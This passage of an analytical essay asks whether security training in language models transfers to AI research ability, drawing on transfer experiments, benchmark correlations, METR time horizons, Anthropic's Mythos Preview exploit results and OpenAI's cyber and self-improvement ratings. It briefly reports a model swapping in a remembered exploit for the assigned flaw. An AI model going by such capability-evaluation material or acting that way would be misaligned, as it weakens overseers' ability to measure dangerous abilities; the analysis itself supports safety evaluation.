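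Smaller puzzle experiments seem at first to show much wider transfer. In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) built more than 100 programs that generate puzzles and check the answers, and used them to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model. Training on algorithmic puzzles raised the model's algebra score from 23.8% to 52.9% and its geometry score from 0.8% to 23.2%. The paper reports these gains as 29.1% and 22.3%, which are percentage points rather than relative increases.

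Both of those are maths, which fits the finding that maths scores improve easily from training in other domains. Training on logic puzzles added 13.3 points on cognition puzzles and 9.1 on graph problems. Most other combinations also brought gains, though some were small. However, game scores barely changed after training on algebra or logic. Scores on ARC puzzles, which ask for the hidden rule behind a pattern of coloured squares, fell by about 2 points after training on algebra or on games.

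### What carries over

In the puzzle experiments, training on games raised the algebra score by 21.8 points, although the copy of the model that trained on games hardly learned to play them. In a separate test with a game left out of training, such practice raised the score only from 0% to 3.3%. Skill at the games can't explain the algebra gain because the model barely had any, so the result doesn't seem to fit the idea that transfer means moving a skill from one task to another.

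Something more general must have changed, possibly the way the model presents its answers. Stojanovski and colleagues gave a small extra reward for correct formatting, and rewards rose sharply early in training as the model learned the format. The final tests count only correct answers, but the grading program has to find an answer before it can mark it correct. Some of the gain in algebra may therefore come from problems the model could already solve before training.

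The choice of model makes this worry more serious. When Stojanovski and colleagues trained two models on the same kinds of maths puzzle, the Qwen model's score on MATH, a standard test, rose from 48.5% to 58.2%. Meta's Llama-3.2-3B went from 45.1% to 46.2%, a change small enough to be chance. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier work in which Qwen models improved at maths after training with random rewards, or even with rewards for wrong answers. A rise in maths scores after training on logic puzzles may therefore have nothing to do with logic. A copy trained on random rewards would be a good control. The bug-fixing experiment used a Llama model, so this doubt affects it less.

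Skill with tools is a more useful thing to carry over. In *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models to solve maths problems with a code interpreter, a tool that runs short programs the model writes, then tested them with it on other subjects. Before this training, access to the interpreter lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average on three general tests from 44.7% to 38.7%. After training on maths alone, its average with the interpreter was 53.2%. The model also learned to go back and forth with the interpreter more, from 1.6 exchanges per problem at the start to about 4.

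The transfer was much smaller than the gain in maths. Compared with the untrained model without the tool, the trained model gained 37.0 points on four maths tests and 8.4 on the general ones, a ratio of 0.23. The ratio was 0.19 for the 32-billion-parameter version. For the smaller model, it rises to 0.32 if the untrained model has the tool. These ratios are approximate because the untrained models had received training in following instructions that the models compared with them lacked.

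Transfer also depended on the design of the reward. The full method gives separate rewards for a correct answer and a properly written tool call. When Chen and colleagues removed this two-part reward, the smaller model still scored 37.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 3.2% for the untrained model without the tool. But on questions from many subjects it scored 60.2%, no better than the untrained model's 60.4%. A model can become far better at maths and gain nothing elsewhere, depending on training details that a published benchmark score doesn't show.

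An AI agent doing research would need to know when to run code and how to use the output, so this is encouraging evidence that the skill could transfer to the middle stages of a project. However, the test questions all had known answers, and the model could use the tool at most ten times per problem.

### Reliability and reach

A higher score can mean that a model solves new kinds of problems or solves the old kinds more consistently. Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model separates the two, since better coding may let agents pick apples faster without letting them reach new ones. Researchers can test which has happened by letting the model try each problem many times, before and after training, and measuring *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right. If the original model catches up with the trained one as *k* grows, training has mostly made the model more reliable.

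Cheng and colleagues plotted these curves for the models they had trained on all six domains. On AIME 2024, the smaller trained model was ahead with few attempts, but the original caught up at 64. On zebra puzzles, trained models of both sizes solved problems that the originals didn't solve even with many attempts. So the models gained new ability in logic, which needs training on logic itself. In maths, which benefits from training on other domains, the training improved an ability the original model already had.

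That would limit what coding practice could do for research. It might make a model more reliable at experiments it can already plan, without helping it find ideas that are now beyond it. But the evidence is thin. With the larger model, the curves for AIME 2024 never crossed, so a bigger model may become able to solve new problems in maths too. The curves also shift with how random the model's answers are, and Cheng and colleagues warn against treating them as a firm boundary.

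### Taking a skill out

Developers can also run the experiment in reverse, by removing one kind of training and seeing what the model loses. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, did something close to this in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro. It planned to publish the model's weights, and nobody can recall a published model that turns out to be dangerous. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company took material related to cyberattacks out of the training data. It also trained a version without those cuts, and compared the two on its own test of exploiting real software flaws:

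| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro as released, without attack material | 81% |
| K3.1 Pro with attack material | 90.5% |

With the attack material, the model scored 57.2 points higher than its predecessor. Without it, the model still scored 47.7 points higher, which is 83% of the full gain. But percentages understate differences near the top of a scale, and removing the material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. A common correction is to use log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which give more weight to each point near 0% or 100%. In log-odds, the predecessor scores −0.69, the model without the material 1.45, and the model with it 2.25, so the material accounts for 27% of the gain. By either measure, at least 70% of the improvement in hacking came without the attack material.

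The rest may have come from K3.1 Pro's broader training. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, K3.1 Pro is K3 with a great deal of further training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains. Exploiting a flaw requires reading unfamiliar code, running tools and recovering from failed attempts, and ordinary programming tasks teach all of these. Anthropic gives a similar account of its Mythos Preview. The filter may also have missed relevant material. A record of how programmers fixed a security flaw can teach a model a good deal about exploiting it, even if nobody would label the record attack material. K3.1 Pro also started from K3, so the filtering came too late to affect what K3 had already learned.

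The case is fairly good evidence that a developer can't keep hacking skill low just by filtering the later stages of training while improving everything else. It is weaker evidence about whether security training helps with ordinary coding. The released model was still very good at programming after the cuts, scoring 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. But without a score for the version trained with attack material, we can't tell how much the cuts lowered its coding ability. A score of 66% for that version would mean the removed training had contributed almost nothing to ordinary coding, while 72% would mean security training was helping with other work too.

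K3 shows that a model's general ability can far exceed its hacking skill. NIST, the US standards agency, reported a joint British and American evaluation in which models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the most capable US models reached step 28.5. Michael Kratsios, a US science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Fable, an Anthropic model, and according to The Decoder, the weak hacking results fit that accusation. If it is true, and if the copied outputs contained little hacking, K3 would be a large-scale example of Huan and colleagues' finding that imitation teaches a model little beyond what the examples contain. K3.1 Pro's jump to 81% after heavy reinforcement learning would then resemble the gains in maths that outside training brings out.

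A developer's choice of data can change a cyber score by almost ten points, which matters to anyone who uses the score as an early warning of research ability. That change is small compared with the 48-point rise between the two releases, but a more thorough filter, applied from the start of pre-training, might change the score much more.

### The distance to research

All the experiments that isolate a single domain used models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, while K3 has nearly 3 trillion. It is unclear which way this biases the results. The pass@k curves suggest that larger models gain more new ability from training, but the transfer ratio for agents with a code interpreter was slightly lower in the larger model. A large commercial model has also been pre-trained on more text, so training in other domains has more existing ability to bring out, and there are perhaps fewer domains in which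 the model starts with no ability.

The tasks were also short. The six-domain study limited a model's answer to about 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the bug-fixing model worked with a total of 16,000, including the code it was repairing. A research agent may work for many hours and must remember what it tried at the start. Transfer also shrank as the tests got harder, and research is harder than any of them. The ratio of 0.36 between maths and other exam questions is therefore more likely to be too high than too low as an estimate for research.

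None of these studies tested whether a model could pick a research question or decide whether a 1% gain was real. Maths and logic puzzles, like debugging, give a model little practice at checking whether a result is due to chance, a habit that Jaffe and Sherburn found missing in a leading model.

Published experiments that train a model on security tasks and then test its research ability are hard to find, although the materials for one exist. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, from November 2026, introduces a model trained to find and confirm exploitable vulnerabilities. A good experiment would start with several copies of one model. One copy would train on finding vulnerabilities, another would train on an unrelated skill with the same amount of computing, and a third would receive random rewards. Each copy would then design experiments for a fixed second model to carry out, as in Jaffe and Sherburn's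 study, so that better coding alone couldn't raise its score. If the security-trained copy designed better experiments than the other two, its training would have improved its judgement.

Companies have little commercial reason to train a model on one domain and test it on another. Cheng and colleagues found that training on a mixture of all six domains worked about as well for each one as training on that domain alone, and sometimes better. A developer that wants a model to be good at everything can train it on everything, as Moonshot AI did, and never learn which part of the training helped with what. But Moonshot already has two versions of K3.1 Pro, one with attack material in its training and one without. Running both on the same research tasks would cost very little compared with training them, and the difference in their scores would directly measure how much that material contributes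 to research.

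## Correlations between benchmarks across many models

Few developers run training experiments that isolate one domain, but nearly all publish benchmark scores. Researchers can use those scores to check which benchmark results rise and fall together across models. If models that do well on security tests nearly always do well on research-like tests too, the two abilities seem to be linked.

### Reducing a table to one factor

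The standard tool for this is *principal component analysis* (PCA), which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most across models. Suppose there are ten benchmarks, rescaled so that their scores are equally spread out. If all ten scores rose and fell together, one weighted sum would capture all the variation, but if they were unrelated, the best sum would capture only about a tenth of it. PCA then finds a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. When the first sum gives every benchmark a positive weight and captures far more variation than the others, researchers call it a *general capability factor*.

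Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used PCA to forecast what stronger models would be able to do. Forecasters usually relate a model's performance to the computing power used to train it. But model families differ in how efficiently they turn computing power into ability, so forecasters can fit this relation only within one family, often to just three to five models. Ruan and colleagues replaced computing power with the first three principal components of 77 models' scores on seven benchmarks. This let them fit models from every family together, using an S-shaped curve to convert the components into a predicted score on another task. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), they fitted the curves only to low scores and still predicted performance better than laws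 based on computing power or model size. Such forecasts can be accurate even if no one knows why the scores are correlated.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

PCA needs a complete table of scores, but the available table has many gaps. Nobody runs every 2023 model on every 2026 benchmark, and a test on which all the best models score 99% no longer separates them. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) addresses this by using models that took both an old test and a new one to work out how much harder the new one is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) describes the approach. The index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

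Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model one number, its capability *C*, and each benchmark two, its difficulty *D* and its slope *α*. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model should score 50% when its capability equals the difficulty, and the slope determines how quickly the score changes on either side of that point. For example, WeirdML, a test of machine learning on unusual problems, and the ARC-AGI pattern puzzles both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Running the formula backwards gives

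*C* = *D* + ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) / *α*

where *p* is the score. Either 59% on the first test or 72% on the second then gives a capability of about 150, so two quite different percentages are evidence of the same ability.

None of the three numbers is known in advance, so Epoch AI estimates them together. It starts with wide ranges of possible values and finds which combinations make the observed scores likely. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near either end give little information about its capability. The raw scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI rescales it to put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The calculation uses no release dates or computing budgets, so any trend over time has to come from the scores. Ho and colleagues suggest that the method could reveal a sudden acceleration in AI progress, such as one caused by AI automating AI research.

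ECI's formula includes only one kind of ability, so it assumes a general factor. This assumption is reasonable only to the extent that one factor can reproduce the actual benchmark scores.

### What one factor captures

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies PCA to the data behind the index, using benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores. It fills in missing scores with estimates from the most similar models, which may make the table look more regular than complete data would. The first component captures about half the variance. Its weights are all positive and fairly even, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to 0.19 for the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark.

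A second component, the largest pattern left in the scores after general capability, barely stood out from what random data would produce. Models scored high on it if they were good at office work and operating a computer, and low if they were good at advanced maths and understanding video. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest all came from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness".

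Simple correlations show a similar pattern. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories (one passage of the write-up swaps the two figures). The benchmarks' correlations with ECI ranged from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90, but ECI uses those same benchmarks as inputs.

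Researchers disagree about how many factors explain the correlations between benchmarks. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues, which found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), with one by Ilic from the same year, which found a single general factor. It attributes the disagreement partly to sets of tests that don't cover the full range of abilities. Tests of only maths, coding and question-answering can't show whether the ability to choose a research question depends on the same factor.

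### Time horizons in different domains

Percentages from different domains are hard to compare, since 60% on one test may take less skill than 30% on another. Time horizons offer a common scale, the time people need to complete the tasks. METR estimates them by fitting a curve that shows how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied this method to nine existing benchmarks. On science questions, maths contests and programming, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, or about two years behind, but doubled at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software took around 20 months to double. METR had to estimate how long many of the tasks take humans, and it warns that people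 may tend to build benchmarks in domains where progress is about to happen.

Several groups have measured cyber horizons separately. Peters (2025) found a doubling time of about five months across five security benchmarks, and a horizon of six minutes for the best models of June 2025. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, later tested models with the help of ten security professionals and put the horizon of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex at about three hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The UK institute's figures come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which uses an 80% success rate, and the figures for METR's own tasks come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

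| Tasks | Measured by | Period | Doubling time in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly software | METR | Since 2019 | 6.5 |
| Mostly software | METR | Since 2023 | 4.3 |
| Mostly software | METR | Since 2024 | 2.9 |
| Mostly software, 80% success | AISI, from METR's data | Since late 2024 | 4.2 |
| Cyber | Lyptus Research | Since 2019 | 9.8 |
| Cyber | Lyptus Research | Since 2024 | 5.7 |
| Cyber, 80% success | AISI | Since late 2024 | 4.7 |

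The doubling times agree only loosely. AISI's figures for cyber and software are close, but since 2024 METR's software horizon has doubled every 2.9 months and Lyptus Research's cyber horizon every 5.7 months. Over two years, those rates would multiply the software horizon by about 300 and the cyber horizon by about 19. Some of the gap may come from the choice of models and tasks. AISI's estimate for cyber fell from 8 months to 4.7 between November 2025 and February 2026, a bigger change than the difference between its cyber and software figures. Some agreement is also to be expected, since METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists cybersecurity among the main kinds of task in its set.

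Models' time horizons are much less certain than their growth rate. METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for errors in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

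Doublings of an AI time horizon don't all represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes hardly differed in difficulty for AI, so raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Time horizons in two domains could therefore double at the same rate even if models made very different amounts of progress in them.

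In November 2026 METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), covers abilities that could speed up AI research. According to Newsroom America's summary, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities kept growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. Models also designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful.

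Forecasters who convert a general score into a time horizon can miss this difference. When the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) first appeared, a gain of 5 points roughly matched one doubling of METR's time horizon, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from ECI with those OpenAI and Google measured on work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

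### Why correlation is not transfer

Suppose that a cyber benchmark and a research benchmark correlate at 0.9 across many models, and that each correlates at 0.95 with general capability. The *partial correlation* measures how far the two still move together among models with the same general capability. With *x* for cyber, *y* for research and *g* for general capability, it is

(*r*_xy − *r*_xg × *r*_yg) / √((1 − *r*_xg²) × (1 − *r*_yg²))

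Here that gives

(0.9 − 0.95 × 0.95) / √(0.0975 × 0.0975) = −0.0025 / 0.0975 = −0.03

Among equally capable models, knowing the cyber score would be almost no help in predicting the research score, despite the original correlation of 0.9.

Small errors in the inputs can change this result completely. If each benchmark correlated at 0.90 with general capability, the partial correlation would be 0.47. Entering Epoch AI's published medians, 0.73 for the correlation between two benchmarks and 0.90 for each benchmark's correlation with ECI, gives −0.42. That would mean that among models with the same ECI, those better at one benchmark tend to be worse at the other. More probably, the medians shouldn't be combined in this way. A benchmark's correlation with ECI can draw on every model that took it, while two benchmarks may have only five models in common. ECI also includes both benchmarks' scores.

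A partial correlation near zero doesn't rule out transfer either. If practice with code makes a model better at everything, it raises general capability, and holding general capability constant removes that effect from the correlation. The calculation can only detect a link between cyber skill and research skill beyond what both share with other skills.

The choice of models also affects the original correlation. METR's results cover models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and Epoch AI points out that models so far apart will rank the same way on almost any test. Suppose two benchmarks correlate at 0.9 only because both measure general capability, each with its own random error. If the models' general capability were half as spread out, the same benchmarks would correlate at 0.69.

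### Few developers with many goals

Standard formulas for confidence intervals treat each model as independent evidence. But a few companies make most of the leading models, and successive models from one company share data, methods and sometimes weights. Suppose 60 models come from six developers, ten from each, and the correlation between models from the same developer is 0.8. A common correction divides the 60 by 1 + 9 × 0.8, leaving the equivalent of about seven independent models. A measured correlation of 0.9 would have a 95% interval from 0.84 to 0.94 with 60 independent models, but from 0.46 to 0.99 with seven.

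Developers also tend to want their models to be good at the same things. When Google released Gemini 3, it published a table of nineteen varied benchmarks on which the model led. Such a table could result from skills that improved separately as easily as from skill in one area carrying over to others.

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise or lower that ability. In the "contingent" world, abilities are independent, but developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding and its models weren't exceptional at advanced maths. It considers developers' heavy spending on specialised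 training data stronger evidence, though developers might spend that money even if training in one domain helped greatly with others.

In the contingent world, scores can keep rising together as long as developers can afford the data and computing power. But an ability that is hard to train, such as choosing a research question, could lag even while the abilities that benchmarks cover remain correlated.

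### Models that depart from the general line

Researchers can learn more from a model that departs from the usual correlation between benchmarks than from another that follows it. Suppose ordinary models at a given level of general capability score 60% on cyber tasks and 30% on research tasks, and a developer gives one of them extra security training that raises its cyber score to 80%. If its research score stays at 30%, none of the gain has carried over. If its research score rises to 36%, the transfer ratio is the 6-point research gain divided by the 20-point cyber gain, or 0.3.

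ECI is poorly suited to finding highly specialised models. Epoch AI warns that they may receive low scores even if they are excellent in their own field. A developer that tests a security model only on security may also not publish enough usable scores for ECI to include it. The table therefore consists mostly of models meant to be good at many things.

Even so, some general-purpose models are noticeably stronger in one field. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares two leading models on Epoch AI's separate indices for maths and software engineering. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and a record 170 on maths, but 164 on software. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 overall and 167 on software. Astra was therefore ahead overall but behind in software, although gaps of two or three points may partly be chance. Like the earlier Claude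 models' weakness at maths, this suggests that leading in one technical field doesn't guarantee leading in another. Some skill may still have carried over, because Astra might have done worse at software without its maths training.

Kimi K3 is weaker at hacking than its general ability would predict, the opposite of what a security specialist would show. Claude Mythos Preview is the best candidate for a model with unusually strong cyber skill. Epoch AI combined its collection of security benchmarks into a cyber version of ECI, on which Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval of 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. By contrast, on METR's tasks, which are mostly software, including Mythos Preview shortened AISI's estimate of the doubling time only from 4.2 months to 4.

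Cyber skill thus seems to have jumped further than software skill, but the two measurements are not directly comparable. METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview, which Epoch AI considers very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, while the seven-month lead was measured for the stronger version from April 2026. METR also considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable with that set of tasks. AISI's cyber test was also too easy to measure how far above the trend Mythos Preview was, because the model completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt.

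## Cyber and research ability in successive models

AI companies release new models every few months, and researchers can check with each release whether security skill and research skill rise together. Comparing these models can't isolate what caused a gain, but it does show the order in which the abilities appeared, and it would show if a model had one without the other.

### From Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview

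Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares it with the company's earlier Claude Opus 4.6. In one test, the models had to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits. Opus 4.6 had found these flaws, and the next version of Firefox fixed them. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and got part of the way another 29 times.

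A second comparison covered about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash a model could cause on a five-level severity scale. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 crashes at the two lowest levels and one at the third. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the two lowest levels, a few at the third and fourth, and ten at the fifth, where an attacker would control what the program does next.

Mild crashes a little more than doubled, while the most severe kind went from none to ten and the Firefox exploits from two to 181. An exploit usually needs several steps to work in a row, which can make ordinary progress look like a sudden jump. Suppose an exploit takes ten steps, and two models can both do every step but differ in how reliably they do it. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time will complete 0.6% of its exploits, and one that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete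 60%.

This makes it easier to believe Anthropic's explanation that the cyber skill came from general gains rather than security training. Carlini and colleagues add that the improvements that made the model better at repairing flaws also made it better at exploiting them. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro is consistent with this explanation, since most of its gain in hacking came without any attack material in the new training.

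Both cases suggest that broad improvement raises security skill, but they don't show that security practice improves broader abilities, which is the question here. On Anthropic's account, the jump in April resulted from earlier improvement elsewhere in the model. If so, a high cyber score would still be a warning that research ability may be high too, but extra security training would make the score a less reliable indicator.

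Mythos Preview was also highly autonomous within this narrow field. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it for exploits in the evening and found complete, working ones the next morning. A research agent must also be able to work unsupervised overnight, but here the engineers had supplied the goal, and a working exploit was clear evidence of success.

### Whether smaller models could have found the same flaws

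The security start-up AISLE objected that the improvement in finding flaws was smaller than it looked. When AISLE showed small, freely available models the right pieces of code, some of them recognised several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. If small models can do that, the discoveries may owe more to the size of Anthropic's search than to the skill of its model.

But picking out the right piece of code is a large part of the work. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, took a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000. It produced several dozen findings, including a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be. Giving a model the flawed passage reproduces only that run and omits the rest of the search.

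It also leaves out false alarms. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of them flawed, and a small model flags 90% of the flawed ones but also 10% of the sound ones. Somebody then has to check 1,008 functions to find 9 real flaws. A better model that flags 90% of the flawed functions but only 1% of the sound ones will also catch 9 flaws, with about 100 false alarms. Both models would score 90% on a test that contains only flawed functions.

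Epoch AI takes a position between the two sides. It accepts that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and thinks Mythos Preview is better mostly because it raises fewer false alarms and judges more accurately which flaws are serious. Epoch AI's main evidence for the older models' ability comes from curl, a heavily audited code library whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and made four false reports, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than the earlier tools.

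Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The count can't separate the effect of a better model from that of the heavier spending on the search in those months. The evidence for a gain in exploit development is stronger, because the old and new models worked on the same Firefox flaws.

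If Epoch AI is right, the models improved partly in a kind of judgement. Professional reviewers checked 198 of Mythos Preview's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. Researchers also rank findings by importance when they decide which surprising results to follow up, but Kanke found that models were poor at ranking their own proposed experiments. The contrast is only suggestive because the models and tasks differ, but research proposals do lack the agreed scale and the many graded past examples that security has for severity.

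### OpenAI's thresholds for cyber and self-improvement

OpenAI offers a longer record, because it rates each major model on both abilities. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, sets two capability thresholds in each field, called High and Critical. These are the definitions in the version of April 2025, slightly condensed:

| Field | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
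| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to attacking at scale, by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets from only a general goal |
| AI Self-Improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, as shown by an agent better than human research scientists or by a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

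A few successful runs are strong evidence that a model has crossed a cyber threshold, because those thresholds concern what it can do at all. The High threshold in self-improvement concerns how much the model helps across a whole company's research, so a few successes among many failures would not be enough, even if they were outstanding.

The assistant in that definition is also an engineer, so a model could reach High by writing code, fixing bugs and running experiments that people had chosen, which are the software-like stages of research. Only Critical requires autonomous research ability.

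OpenAI has given its models these ratings:

| Model | Released | Cybersecurity | AI Self-Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | December 2025 | Below High | Below High |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | High | Below High |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | July 2026 | High | Below High |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Critical | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | Critical | Below High |
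| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | Critical | High |

OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High as a precaution, because it had no definite evidence that the model met the definition but couldn't rule it out. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for the July models, likewise describes the company as "treating" all three as High in cybersecurity. The date a model first counts as High therefore depends partly on how cautious OpenAI is, which may differ between the two fields.

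### Critical in one field and below High in the other

In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra became the first OpenAI model to receive ratings this far apart. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests by Irregular, an AI security company. Irregular's FrontierCyber suite tests whether models can find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship. On another Irregular suite, made up of long attack scenarios, Astra's average success rate was 59%, up from 27%. Epoch AI lists earlier results on that suite, including 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for its successor, Mythos 5.

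OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel, supervising for safety but not contributing ideas or steering the search. Astra had a working exploit for the browser after 29 hours, but against a build that turned out to lack some of the normal protections. It needed another 12 hours to succeed against the official release. It exploited the operating system in less than 12 hours. Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest tier.

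To assess self-improvement, OpenAI gave Astra 41 real bugs from its own research experiments that had each taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05% (32 of 41), clearly better than GPT-5.6 Sol but below OpenAI's indicative level for High.

A score of 38% on the security challenges accompanied a Critical rating, while a score of 78% on the research bugs accompanied a rating below High. The two scores can't be compared, because the security suite contains flaws that nobody had found and the research suite contains bugs that OpenAI's staff had already fixed. Each of the 41 research bugs is also worth 2.4 percentage points, so a few lucky or unlucky attempts could change the score a good deal. If those bugs are a fair sample of research bugs in general, solving 32 of them is compatible with a true success rate of about 63% to 88%.

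The result is still informative because security skill should carry over most easily to debugging. Both tasks involve searching a lot of unfamiliar code for behavior its programmers didn't intend. OpenAI similarly expects debugging to be an early sign of rising research ability, because it often requires searching through a lot of information but no new infrastructure. Yet a model that can break into a protected browser unaided missed nine bugs that people had fixed.

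One likely reason is that research bugs can be hard to notice. A security flaw makes a program crash or expose something it should protect, so the model gets immediate confirmation that it has found one. A bug in a training run may only make the finished model slightly worse, which could equally be the result of chance or a bad idea. The security tests also require only one success. In the browser test, Astra could use up to 64 subordinate agents, and only one of them had to find a way in.

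Some of Astra's cyber skill may come from memory. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test built from known flaws in a browser component, but OpenAI suspects that Astra had seen some of those flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. Memory can't explain all of its skill, because Astra also did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on flaws disclosed after its training data ended. Astra would have much less to remember about bugs from OpenAI's private experiments, so memory would tend to widen the apparent gap between its security and research abilities.

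Other results in the same report help to test the idea of a common cause. If a general improvement had raised everything together, Astra should have beaten GPT-5.6 Sol in other technical fields too:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber challenges solved | 15% | 38% |
| Working out what a program does without its source code, up to four tries | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Rebuilding AI models for biology from published papers, as a share of published performance | 69% | 83% |
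| Predicting how changes to a protein affect its function (explained variance) | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Predicting how well variants of a gene-therapy virus assemble (rank correlation) | 0.529 | 0.528 |

Astra improved greatly at analysing programs and clearly at rebuilding published models, which is mostly implementation. It improved somewhat at one of the two prediction tasks and not at all at the other. OpenAI had set an indicative level of 0.60 for both, so it thought higher scores were possible, although noise in laboratory data limits how accurate any prediction can be. Whatever made Astra so much better at security also helped it build things from a description, but helped much less with predicting how an experiment will turn out, which is closer to what a scientist does when choosing between hypotheses.

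### Five tests of self-improvement

The debugging test is one of five that OpenAI uses for AI Self-Improvement. OpenAI introduced the set with GPT-5.6 Sol because models had nearly mastered one older test and another contained questions that were impossible to answer under the test conditions.

| Test | What the model must do | What earns a score |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find and fix 41 bugs from OpenAI's own experiments | Bugs resolved |
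| KernelGen 1P | Write fast low-level programs for OpenAI's own AI chips | Correct results and less delay than a baseline |
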